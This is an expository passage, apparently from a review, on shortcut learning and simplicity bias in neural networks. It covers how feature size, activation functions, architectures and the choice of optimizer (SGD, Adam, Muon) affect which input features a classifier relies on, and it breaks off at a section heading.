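Texture had a size advantage in the conflict images because it filled the background as well as the object. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether size alone can make a network prefer a feature, even one that predicts the label less well, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

The researchers distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, which they define as anything that makes a network use the feature more than the statistics of the data justify. Photographs mix the two properties, since a background can be both large and predictive of the label, so they generated data in which they could set each property separately.

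### Two features of adjustable size

Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of each number predicts the label, and μ determines how often that prediction is right. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90 per cent, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85 per cent.

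The generator then hides both numbers in a list x of 100 entries:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c set how much each feature is amplified. A large α represents a feature that appears in many copies or varies over a wide range. The generator can also change a feature's availability by nesting, which passes the feature through several layers of a random network, so a classifier must undo more steps to recover it.

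Amplifying a feature does not change which decisions are best. If a feature becomes 64 times as large, a linear classifier can divide its weight on that feature by 64 and give the same answers.

Neither feature predicts the class perfectly in these data, so even the best classifier uses both, and some reliance on the shortcut is justified. Hermann and colleagues found the best classifier with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two bell-shaped classes. With predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent and the feature correlation of 0.6 that they used, this classifier gives z_c about two and a half times the weight of z_s.

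They then tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. The two features point to different labels in half of these combinations, which serve as a conflict test. If a classifier gives the shared answer wherever the features agree, its reliance score is 2q − 1, where q is the share of conflicting combinations in which it follows the shortcut. The score is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score.

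### Amplification against predictivity

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples by minimising the squared difference between its output and the label. The core feature always had a predictivity of 90 per cent. Networks preferred an equally predictive shortcut if it was more amplified, and with enough amplification they preferred even a less predictive one. One network plotted in the paper had a bias of 0.53, meaning it followed the shortcut for about 26 percentage points more of the conflicting combinations than the best classifier did. The pattern also held when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8.

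Deeper networks had a larger bias in a comparison where the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's amplification and a predictivity of 85 per cent.

The size of the bias also depended on the type of unit. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, while a tanh unit squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. Both produced a larger bias than linear units, which do neither, and a single hidden layer of either was enough to cause a bias. Networks with linear units stayed close to the best classifier.

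As simplicity would predict, networks preferred the less nested feature (the one that had passed through fewer random layers) when both features had the same amplification.

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into pictures. Each image contained a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The value of z_s set the circle's colour and z_c set the square's. The smaller object covered 400 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels, and the circle was up to five times as large. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, from random weights.

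When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. An earlier study by Wolff and Wolff found that networks tend to classify an image by the larger of two objects with opposing labels.

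### A tie in simplicity with a consistent winner

"Classify by the colour of the circle" and "classify by the colour of the square" are equally simple rules. Each needs one threshold on one colour, so both have the same number of linear pieces, and a program for one becomes a program for the other by swapping the shape it looks for. The rules for the 100-entry lists are also equally simple, because each uses the sign of one number, however much that number is amplified.

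Among equally complex slabs, the winner varied with the random seed, as expected from a tie. Here the larger feature won on average over repeated runs, so something other than the complexity ranking favoured it.

The runs with a less predictive shortcut are stronger evidence against the theory. A learner that trades simplicity against fit should prefer the better-fitting of two equally simple rules, but the networks leaned towards the worse-fitting one. A designer who trusted simplicity would have expected the networks to rely on the small square and would have had no reason to guard against the large circle.

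### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why ReLU networks favour larger features and linear ones do not. It relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, this function stays nearly constant during training, so one can write the trained network's predictions as a sum of fixed patterns, called eigenfunctions. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

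The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that examples vary little within each class. Under that assumption, a linear network has one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue, and a ReLU network has two. The researchers rescaled one feature slightly and calculated how much the direction of the predictions changed, ignoring their size.

In a linear network, rescaling either feature multiplies the only pattern by a constant. The direction of the predictions stays the same, so the network is equally insensitive to both features. In a ReLU network, rescaling changes the proportions in which the two patterns mix. The sensitivities to the two features then differ, and the difference has the sign of

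a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ sets its predictivity as before. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. By this formula, a shortcut with a predictivity of 85 per cent needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of a 90 per cent core feature to overtake it. One with a predictivity of 60 per cent needs about five times the amplification.

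This prediction is more precise than any that a simplicity ranking has given so far, but it depends on strong approximations. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative, and the proof replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic one. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) call the assumption of little variation within classes "somewhat risky", because examples in real data sets are widely scattered.

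The theorem also uses "unbiased" in a different sense from the experiments. In terms of the original numbers, its linear predictor gives each z a weight proportional to a²μ, so doubling a feature's amplification would quadruple its weight. Such a predictor would do badly on the conflict grid. The linear networks in the experiments avoided this because, when fully trained, they could use the variation within each class to correct for amplification. The approximation removes that variation, so the theorem does not by itself explain why the trained linear networks came so close to the best classifier.

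### Smaller weights as a form of simplicity

A defender of simplicity could reply that the larger feature is simpler if the simplest network is the one with the smallest weights. A network that computes an object's colour by averaging over its n pixels needs a weight of 1/n on each pixel, so the combined size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 1/√n. For an object with four times as many pixels, the combined size is half as large. By this measure, the circle and the square are no longer equally simple.

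The lack of bias in linear networks is compatible with this reply but does not support it. These networks could also have used smaller weights by relying on the amplified feature, but a preference for small weights only matters when several solutions fit the data equally well. Here, the inputs varied in just two directions and the classes overlapped, so exactly one linear function of the two features minimised the squared error. With classes of equal size, its boundary is the same as the best classifier's.

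A fairer test needs a linear model that can fit its data in several ways, like the one in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each input had 300 entries. One, the core feature, always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label in 90 per cent of the training examples and was ten times as large as the core feature. The other 298 were noise.

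They trained a linear model on 1,000 such examples with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. The model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 per cent, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. A model that used only the core feature would have scored 100 per cent.

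This happens because, with cross-entropy and separable classes, training moves a linear model towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a given safety margin. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has as much effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut points to the wrong class in a tenth of the examples, but the model can use their noise entries to fit them. Puli and colleagues proved that the smallest-weight solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions are few, the noise entries are many and the shortcut is large enough.

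So linear models can be biased towards large features, and the reply passes this test. But the same paper also shows that the result depends on the objective. Its second theorem is that a linear model with fewer entries than examples must rely on the core feature alone if it classifies all examples with the same margin. Zero squared error requires equal margins, because every output must equal its label. A linear model fully trained on squared error would therefore ignore the shortcut on the same data. Ranking the features by the weights they need would predict which one the model uses under only one of the two objectives.

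Lim and colleagues add evidence that small weights are not the whole explanation. They found that when most examples carried the shortcut, linear networks relied on it more heavily even under squared error. A strong penalty on large outputs, which stops a network from widening its margins, did not remove the effect. This does not contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found linear networks nearly unbiased after subtracting the reliance that the data's statistics justified.

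The reply remains a conjecture for the ReLU networks, which were trained on squared error with overlapping classes. Testing it would require comparing the weights of networks that rely on the large feature with those of equally accurate networks that rely on the small one. Learning speed is another possible explanation. In a linear network, making a feature k times as large makes its contribution to the output grow about k² times as fast, because both the update to its weight and the effect of that weight are k times as large. A ReLU network might fit most examples through the large feature before the small one contributes much, then fit the remaining examples in some other way.

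The small-weights measure also made the wrong prediction in the slab experiments, so a designer would need to know beforehand where to trust it.

### Measuring availability before training

Availability helps a designer only if it can be measured before seeing which feature the network uses. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the available feature is defined as the one the network used. The researchers set the amplification themselves in the synthetic data, but photographs have no such setting.

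*What shapes feature representations?* suggests using linear decodability in the untrained network to predict which feature the trained network will favour. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which two features, chosen from colour, shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, which matched the order in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label.

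The same study used 32-bit inputs to test whether networks prefer an easy feature to a more predictive one. Half of the bits carried a feature that a linear classifier could extract, and the other half carried one that required an exclusive or. The harder feature was correct 90 per cent of the time. Small fully connected networks preferred the easier feature even when it was correct only 80 per cent of the time, and untrained networks again favoured it too.

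This check takes little compute, and its predictions held in these experiments. But the experiments included only two comparisons between visual features, and the measure was wrong about texture and shape in ImageNet networks. It also has trouble accounting for feature size. In the 100-entry lists of Hermann and colleagues, a linear classifier can recover both numbers exactly from the input at any amplification, so the two features tie on decodability from the input, just as they do on the simplicity of their rules.

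Lim and colleagues' measure does respond to size. It scores how closely a feature's labels align with the fastest-learned patterns of the network's tangent kernel. On digits with a corner patch as the shortcut, the score rose as the patch grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on a set of bird photographs and a set of face photographs.

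The photograph results are weaker as predictions than they may seem, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by hand after seeing the trained network's test-set answers, so they already knew what it had learned. They also report that the score can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the data. The score requires a particular network, so it measures how a feature and that network fit together, which a ranking of features alone cannot do.

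### Backgrounds in photographs

Hermann and colleagues tested availability in photographs with Waterbirds, a data set of birds cut out and placed on land or water backgrounds. The task was to tell land birds from water birds. The type of bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 made many more mistakes on images where bird and background disagreed. The best possible classifier would have changed far less. The result was similar for celebrity faces, with the label "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the other.

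On its own, this shows only that the network relied on the background more than it should have, so the researchers changed the images. Accuracy on conflicting images rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made the network rely more on the bird. The background also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, even though only its last layer learned the new task.

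These changes isolate availability less cleanly than the circle and square did. Like blur and noise in ImageNet training, they may also lower predictivity, since a background without most of its patches may no longer be recognizable as land or water. Either way, the practical advice for designers is to check large background regions before small details.

### Size in newer vision models

Newer models also favour large objects. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and related models. They made images of four objects, one larger than the rest, and found the single-object picture that each model represented most similarly to each image. The large object made up 60 to 87 per cent of the objects retrieved, depending on the model, compared with the 25 per cent expected if size had no effect. On real photographs, its share was 37 to 44 per cent.

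Abbasi and colleagues give an explanation that resembles amplification. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and a large object fills more of them, so it receives more of the attention used to build the final summary of the image. But they also found that the captions in CLIP's training data tend to mention larger objects earlier. Size may therefore help predict the caption, and the experiment does not separate this effect from availability.

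Position matters as well as size. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of an image to the edge removed "dog" from the main concepts in CLIP's representation.

The strength of the size effect depends on how a model reaches its answer. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of CLIP with a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. The generator-based classifier adds noise to an image and picks the caption that best helps it predict that noise. Both models used the same text encoder and had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed.

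| | Large object changed in the caption | Small object changed in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.7% | 76.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.3% | 58.5% |

The generator-based classifier did little better than chance (50 per cent) when the wrong word referred to a small object. Fathi and colleagues attribute this to its scoring rule, which sums the prediction error over all pixels. Even when the error was concentrated on the right object, a large unchanged object could contribute enough error to hide the difference. The correct captions named the large object first in one condition and last in the other, but the error on that object followed almost the same course in both. This suggests that the cause was size rather than word order.

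The same classifier depended more on backgrounds than CLIP did. Giving the background a conflicting texture reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.4 to 72.4 per cent and CLIP's from 97.5 to 90.1 per cent. Both models saw the same objects at the same sizes, so a measure of availability based only on pixel counts could have predicted the direction of the effect but not the difference in its size between the models. The main patterns reappeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and training objective.

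## How activation function and architecture change the feature learned

The ReLU and tanh units in the size experiments differ only in their activation function, the formula that turns a unit's weighted input into its output. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing this formula can make a network use a different feature in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They used collages of digits and photographs like those in the original study, where standard networks had relied on the digit alone.

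### Learning an activation function

Researchers usually choose an activation function by hand, but Teney and colleagues had an algorithm search for one. The algorithm represents the function by its values at about 50 evenly spaced inputs between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. The function can therefore be smooth, jagged or wavy, and need not resemble ReLU.

The search has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network in the usual way with the activation function fixed. The outer loop measures the network's error on separate validation data and adjusts the heights slightly to reduce it. Each pass of the inner loop starts from new random weights and a new split of the data, because otherwise the activation function might suit only one starting point. To save computation, the first passes last only a few steps and later ones grow longer. After the search, the researchers freeze the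 activation function and use it to train new networks.

The outer loop optimizes only for accuracy on the validation data. Teney and colleagues measured complexity afterwards, using total variation, which is how much a network's output goes up and down between training examples. They picked two examples with different labels, moved in a straight line between them in input space, and recorded the output at 100 points. They subtracted the straight line joining the first output to the last, so that a linear function would score zero. They then added up the sizes of the changes from point to point and averaged the totals over 200 such paths.

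With five points, for example, outputs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all become 0 after the subtraction, so their total variation is 0. Outputs of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 become 0, 0.75, −0.5, 0.25 and 0. The sizes of the changes from each point to the next add up to a total variation of 3.

Total variation agreed closely with a frequency-based measure across many trained networks. But it describes the whole function a trained network computes, so a designer cannot use it to rank features before training. It also depends on the distances between examples, so its values cannot be compared between data sets.

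For ordinary image classification, the search found little to improve. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smoothed version much like GELU, which many networks already use. The gains were larger when networks had to predict an image's class as a number on a scale. In this task, a learned activation function raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 42.9 to 54.1 per cent. Across the image sets, the more accurate networks generally had higher total variation. On the house numbers, however, networks with ReLU and with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same total variation, so this measure of complexity does not account for everything the activation function changed.

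### From the digit to the photograph

The collages combined all ten classes of digits with all ten classes of photographs. In the training set, both halves of each collage indicated the label. In each of two test sets, one half still indicated the label and the other showed a random class. The networks had one hidden layer of 32 units. With ReLU, they relied on the digit, and their accuracy was at chance, 10 per cent, when only the photograph indicated the label.

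Teney and colleagues then searched for two activation functions, one using validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label and the other using collages in which only the digit did. New networks with the first function, trained on the same ambiguous collages as before, relied more on the photograph. The shift was clearest when the researchers also limited how strongly each layer could amplify its input, so the activation function alone did not produce the best results. The effect was weaker for collages of digits and house numbers.

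The shift was also temporary, as the networks came to rely mainly on the digit again with long enough training. Teney and colleagues stopped each run at the step with the best validation accuracy. Even at their best, the networks recognised photographs less accurately than a network trained on collages where only the photograph was informative.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, longer training weakened the shortcut instead, because some training examples conflicted with it. In the collages, the digit always predicted the correct label, so no training example conflicted with the shortcut.

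The experiment shows that a designer can influence which feature a network learns, but not that anyone could have predicted the feature in advance. The search needed validation data in which the digit was useless, and a designer who has such data already knows that the digit is a possible shortcut. Teney and colleagues reported accuracies for the collages but not total variation, so it is unclear whether the networks that used the photograph computed more complex functions or functions that suited photographs for some other reason.

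### Preferences of untrained networks

The idea of changing the activation function came from experiments on untrained networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and evaluated each one on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, which produces a greyscale picture of the function the network computes. They scored each picture's complexity by its frequencies, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well a standard algorithm could compress it. The three scores agreed closely.

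Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight size increased. This is partly because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying a ReLU unit's input by α scales its output without changing the function's shape. Tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs and almost a step for large ones, so multiplying its input creates sharper transitions, and further layers compound them.

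Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard range, removed the influence of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as a transformer's attention layers do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect.

These results qualify Scimeca and colleagues' explanation of simplicity bias, which is that networks learn simple functions because most settings of the weights produce them. Most settings do produce simple functions in ReLU networks, but a deep sine network with large weights mostly produces complex ones.

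Teney and colleagues tested whether the preference survives training by placing a band of uniform brightness beside each handwritten digit. The network had to output a number proportional to both the digit and the band's brightness, which they called its colour. The colour was random in 3 per cent of the training images. The digit was the complex feature here, although it had been the simple one beside a photograph. They multiplied the input of every activation function by a constant, which raises the complexity of an untrained tanh, Gaussian or sine network.

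With a small constant, the trained networks relied on colour. As the constant grew, accuracy on the digit rose to a peak and then fell. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where the complexity the network favours matches that of the digit task. Compared with the later collage result, this is better evidence that complexity itself influences which feature the network learns, because they varied the favoured complexity in steps and measured it before training.

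A designer can still use the measurement only to decide in which direction to adjust a network. In the paper's formal statement, the complexity of the trained function rises with that of the untrained one, but nobody knows by how much. The researchers found the best constant by trying many values. More complexity is not always better. A network they built with no preference for any frequency fitted its training data perfectly but gave almost random answers everywhere else.

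Transformers appear to have similar biases. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produced fairly repetitive sequences of tokens. Replacing its GELU activation functions with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

Another experiment separated the effect of the architecture from that of the starting weights. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks first on rapidly varying patterns and then on slowly varying ones. Traces of the rapid patterns remained at first but disappeared with more training. In their 2025 paper, they say that the effects of activation functions, by contrast, remain. The collage networks that went back to the digit do not fit this claim easily, since their activation function had not changed.

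### Blocking the digit during training

Networks with an ordinary activation function can also learn to use the photograph. In his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small fully connected network on the original two-class collages of digits and vehicles. He then trained more networks on the same collages, preventing each from using the main input patterns of the networks before it.

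The method relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions ranked by strength. The top directions on the input side are the patterns to which a layer responds most strongly. After each round of training, Yunis stored the top three directions of every weight matrix. The next round started from new weights, and at every step he removed the part of the update that lay along the stored directions:

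∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

where ∇W is the gradient for a weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the stored directions. He removed the same part from the weights themselves.

In the first round, swapping the digit for one from the other class raised the error rate to nearly 100 per cent, while swapping the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photograph raised the error rate to more than 70 per cent even though the digit still matched the label, so the later networks usually followed the photograph when the two conflicted. All the networks fitted the training collages almost perfectly, but the later ones made more mistakes on new collages.

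Yunis therefore changed what the networks learned. The swap test uses each network's own answers, so a new way of reading out the same internal activity cannot explain the result. In a separate readout test, he trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks. It was right 65.1 per cent of the time for early rounds and 69.3 per cent for late ones. The difference is weak evidence by itself, because the late figure has a reported spread of 3.9 points. The test also suggests that the early networks carried some information about the photograph that their answers did not reflect.

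The order in which features appeared fits a preference for simplicity. The strongest first-layer patterns first detected whole digits, then finer and finer curves in the digit. The networks used the photograph only after the method had blocked most of the usable information in the digit. Switching to the Muon optimizer without blocking anything did not make them use the photograph.

The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features on another set of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4 per cent for groups trained with blocking and 29.8 per cent for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the blocked networks satisfied the constraint by relearning the same features in a rearranged form. Blocking a few directions in a large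 network may therefore not remove a shortcut.

### Parity features in perceptrons and transformers

Changing the activation function does not alter the rest of the network, but Paren compared two whole architectures, transformers and fully connected networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each feature in his data was a k-parity, the parity of a hidden subset of k bits.

Suppose an input has four bits, and the first and third form the hidden subset. The feature is 1 if exactly one of those two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input 1011, both are 1, so the feature is 0. Changing the third bit gives 1001 and changes the feature to 1, while changing the second bit instead gives 1111 and leaves the feature at 0.

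The network has to discover the hidden subset from examples, and a partly correct guess does not help. A prediction based on only the first bit, or on the first and second bits by mistake, would be right half the time, no better than chance. In Paren's data, about half of a feature's bits belong to the subset, so a four-bit feature has six possible subsets and a fourteen-bit feature has 3,432. Paren could therefore make a feature less available by adding bits. He could also lower its predictivity by making it give the wrong label in a chosen share of examples.

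In the test closest to shortcut learning, each input contained five weak features and one strong one. The weak features had two, four or six bits each and predicted the label correctly 60 per cent of the time. The strong feature had between two and fourteen bits and was always correct. A majority vote of the weak features would be correct about 68 per cent of the time, so to do much better a network had to use the strong feature or memorise individual examples.

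With 8,000 training examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed to learn a strong feature of ten or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits, the networks failed only when the strong feature had fourteen. The weak features cannot explain that fit, so the networks must have memorised many examples.

Paren then drew new examples for every training step, which made memorising impossible. The MLPs improved in every case. The transformers often did worse than they had on the fixed training set, and they still failed to learn the strong feature when it was very complex.

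Paren attributes this to the transformers' stronger simplicity bias, which makes it hard for them to learn anything when no simple function predicts the label well. Failing to learn is different from taking a shortcut, but his accuracy results on this data don't separate the two because he did not make the weak and strong features conflict. A low score could mean that a transformer relied on the weak features or that it had learned almost nothing.

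Slow training is another possible explanation. In a test with a single noiseless feature of 18 bits, a transformer trained on 80,000 examples reached 50.6 per cent accuracy on its training data after 10,000 steps and 100 per cent on both training and test data after 100,000. The test with six features also ran for 100,000 steps, but even longer training might have helped.

The difference between the architectures was smaller when the data contained only two features. Paren kept one feature fixed, at eight bits and 85 per cent accuracy, and varied the other. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures always learned to use the better feature, though only the transformers were trained for more steps on larger data sets. The transformers did slightly better when the varied feature was unreliable, and the MLPs usually did better when it was reliable but complex.

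Paren warns against treating the results as a direct comparison of the two architectures. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It received the bits as a sequence of tokens, whereas the MLP received them all at once. Its training also used a lower learning rate and three techniques that the MLP's did not: weight decay, limits on the size of updates, and dropout, which randomly switches off units.

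The transformer probably doesn't have trouble because it has too few parameters. With new examples at every step, an MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned parities of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 had trouble with eight. Tripling the transformer's learning rate did not change the overall pattern in tests with one or two features. Paren did not separate the effects of the architecture from those of the safeguards and the input format.

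### Transformers and LSTMs on noisy inputs

*Trapped by simplicity* compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers computed each label from a clean string of bits, then gave the network a copy with some bits flipped at random. They wanted the network to recover the rule that produced the labels from the clean strings.

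Transformers trained on noisy strings learned some of the clean rules well. When the label was the majority value among a small, odd number of hidden bits, the median of 300 transformers was more accurate than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four hidden bits more often than LSTMs did. For both kinds of rule, the clean rule is also the best predictor on noisy strings, so a network that fits the noisy data well has learned the clean rule.

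For most other rules, a less sensitive rule usually predicts the noisy data better, so a transformer that learns it may just be fitting the data. To test whether transformers are biased towards simpler rules, the researchers looked for a case where the clean rule and a simpler one fit the noisy data almost equally well. They chose a rule that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are 1, and flipped each bit with 20 per cent probability.

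The best rule for the noisy strings differs from the clean rule by also outputting 1 when exactly two bits are 1. A calculation shows that this improves accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points but lowers the average sensitivity from 3.5 to about 2.6. Transformers moved towards this simpler rule. LSTMs also missed the clean rule, but they did so because they memorised the training data.

The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity. When the term's strength was within a narrow range, transformers learned the clean rule, which supports the idea that a preference for low sensitivity had kept them from learning it. The term did not generally help when the simpler rule fitted the noisy data much better. The two architectures thus failed on the same data for different reasons, and ranking the rules by sensitivity would have correctly predicted the mistake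 of only one of them.

### Simplicity bias as a property of the architecture

These cases refute the claim that neural networks inherently prefer simple features. Whether simple or complex functions dominate among random networks depends on the activation function and the size of the weights, and in the colour experiment that bias carried over to the trained networks. The architecture can therefore change the direction of the bias as well as its strength.

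These results do not refute the narrower claim that common architectures have a simplicity bias. Networks with ReLU used the digit until Yunis blocked it, and transformers moved towards the less sensitive of two rules that fitted almost equally well. The clear shifts towards the complex feature required an unusual activation function or a deliberate constraint on training. Paren's transformers failed on a complex feature, as one would expect from a strong simplicity bias, though slow training may also have contributed.

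The simplicity ranking remains a reasonable first guess for a standard ReLU network when one feature is much simpler than the rest. For another architecture, a designer can check whether the guess is more or less reliable by measuring the complexity of untrained networks, which takes little compute. That measurement does not identify the feature the trained network will use, because two architectures can have the same complexity score and still be biased towards different patterns. In the modular arithmetic experiments in *Neural Redshift*, some activation functions failed even after Teney and colleagues had tuned their complexity to the task.

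## How the optimizer changes the feature learned

An optimizer determines how each gradient becomes a weight update. Even with the same architecture and training images, two networks can learn to rely on different features if they are trained with different optimizers. This matters in practice because many developers have switched from Adam, long the default, to Muon, which trains faster. DeepSeek, for example, used Muon for its language model DeepSeek-V4.

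### Three update rules

The gradient G of a weight matrix W has one entry for each weight, which gives the change in the network's error if that weight increases slightly. SGD moves every weight against its own entry:

W ← W − ηG

Here η is the learning rate. A weight whose gradient is four times as large moves four times as far.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and divides one by the square root of the other:

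W ← W − η·m/√v

Adam moves each weight by about ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient has stayed near 4 for a while, m and √v are both about 4, so the weight moves by about η. A weight whose gradient has stayed near 1 also moves by about η. Adam therefore resembles sign descent, in which all weights move equally far and the gradient determines only the direction. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step is exactly sign descent.

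Muon works on the whole matrix instead of on single weights. It uses singular value decomposition, the method with which Yunis found the strongest patterns in a layer, to write the gradient as G = PSQᵀ. The columns of P and Q are directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds the strength of each component. Muon replaces all the non-zero strengths with 1:

W ← W − ηPQᵀ

The full version also averages gradients over recent steps, and it approximates the decomposition because the exact one takes too long.

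Suppose the gradient is a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It has two components, with strengths 4 and 2, and SGD's update keeps that ratio. Muon gives both components strength 1, so its update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weaker component gains relative to the stronger one. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, gives every weight an update of the same size. Its update has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which contain only the stronger component.

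### Strong components first, or all at once

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) built on earlier analyses to study the consequences in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two weight matrices and no activation function, so its output is a linear function of its input. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relation between inputs and targets splits into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction with strength s. Training starts from weights near zero, uses all the data at every step and minimises the squared error.

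Let c be the amount of a component that the network has learned so far, which rises from almost zero to s. With gradient descent in very small steps, it follows

dc/dt = 2c(s − c)

While c is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the time needed to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s.

For Muon, Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version with an exact decomposition and no averaging over steps. Each of the two matrices then gains strength at the same constant speed in every component. The product of the two grows as the square of time and stops when it reaches the target:

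c = min(t², s)

A component of strength s is complete at t = √s.

With strengths of 4 and 1, and a starting value of 0.001 for gradient descent, the formulas give these completion times (for gradient descent, the time to reach 99 per cent of the final value):

| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Simplified Muon | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Time is in different units for the two optimizers, so only the order within each row matters. When gradient descent has practically finished learning the strong component, it has learned about 2 per cent of the weak one. Simplified Muon finishes learning the weak component first, when it has learned only a quarter of the strong one.

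With gradient descent, the network passes through a stage in which it uses a single component, and its function becomes more complex one component at a time. Dragutinović and colleagues call this sequential learning a simplicity bias. Simplified Muon learns all components at the same time, so it has no single-component stage.

The two optimizers still end at the same function here, because only one linear function minimises the error. The theory predicts the order in which the network learns features, but a lasting difference in how much it relies on them needs another cause. One possible cause is the effect in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, where little gradient remained for the slower feature once the network had become confident.

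### A digit and a pixel

To see whether the same pattern appears in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to every MNIST image. The pixel's location depended on the class, so all the sevens, for example, had it in the same place. Both the digit and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on these images with each optimizer, choosing the best learning rate for each.

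In the conflict test, each digit carried the pixel that belonged to the digit before it. By the end of training, the SGD network's answers matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network's answers matched the pixel more often. Training the SGD network ten times as long still left its answers matching the digit more often. Linear classifiers could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned the two features but differed in which one determined their answers.

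By nearly every measure of simplicity, the pixel is a simpler feature than the digit. Ten pixel locations determine the label, so a linear classifier or a very short program can predict it without error. A designer who trusted these measures would have expected SGD, the optimizer with the simplicity bias, to produce the network that relied on the pixel. The small-weights measure might have led to the correct prediction, since it favours features spread over many pixels.

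Dragutinović and colleagues explain the result by supposing that the digit is the stronger feature when the pixel is dim, so SGD learns it first, while Muon learns both together. If so, SGD's advantage should shrink as the pixel gets brighter, and it did. On images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon at low pixel intensities, but Muon overtook it as the intensity increased.

Apart from the brightness test, the researchers inferred the features' strengths from the networks' behaviour, which makes their explanation partly circular. Changing the brightness tests the explanation independently, much as amplifying a feature did in the experiments on size. But the comparison used each network's peak accuracy on images without the pixel, and a designer needs such images to find the peak, as with the learned activation functions.

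The crossover also appeared when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images carried the pixel. SGD did better than Muon and Adam on conflicting images when the pixel was dim, but a bright pixel hurt SGD more than it hurt the other two.

### Adam and the coloured patch

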